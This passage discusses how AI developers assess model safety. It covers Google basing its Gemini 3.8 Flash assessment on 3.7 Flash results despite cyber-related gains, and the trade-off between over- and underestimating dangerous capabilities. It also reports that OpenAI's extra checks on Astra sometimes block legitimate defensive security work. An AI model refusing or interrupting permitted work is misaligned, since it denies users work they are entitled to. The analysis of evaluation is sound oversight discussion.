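Developers also rely on comparisons between versions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) bases its safety assessment on the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash because Google found no material increase in the abilities its safety framework covers. Yet Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* describes substantial gains in software engineering and credits them partly to rigorous training in cybersecurity. Both can be true because a model can improve at repairing code without becoming much better at attacking it. But the 3.7 Flash results are a safe basis for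 assessing 3.8 Flash only if Google's tests would have detected a dangerous improvement.

Overestimating a model also causes problems. OpenAI acknowledges that its extra checks on Astra sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. If the high score had come from memorized answers, users would face those interruptions for little benefit. But in a safety decision, a score that is too low is usually worse, because the developer may release a dangerous ability without the safeguards it needs.
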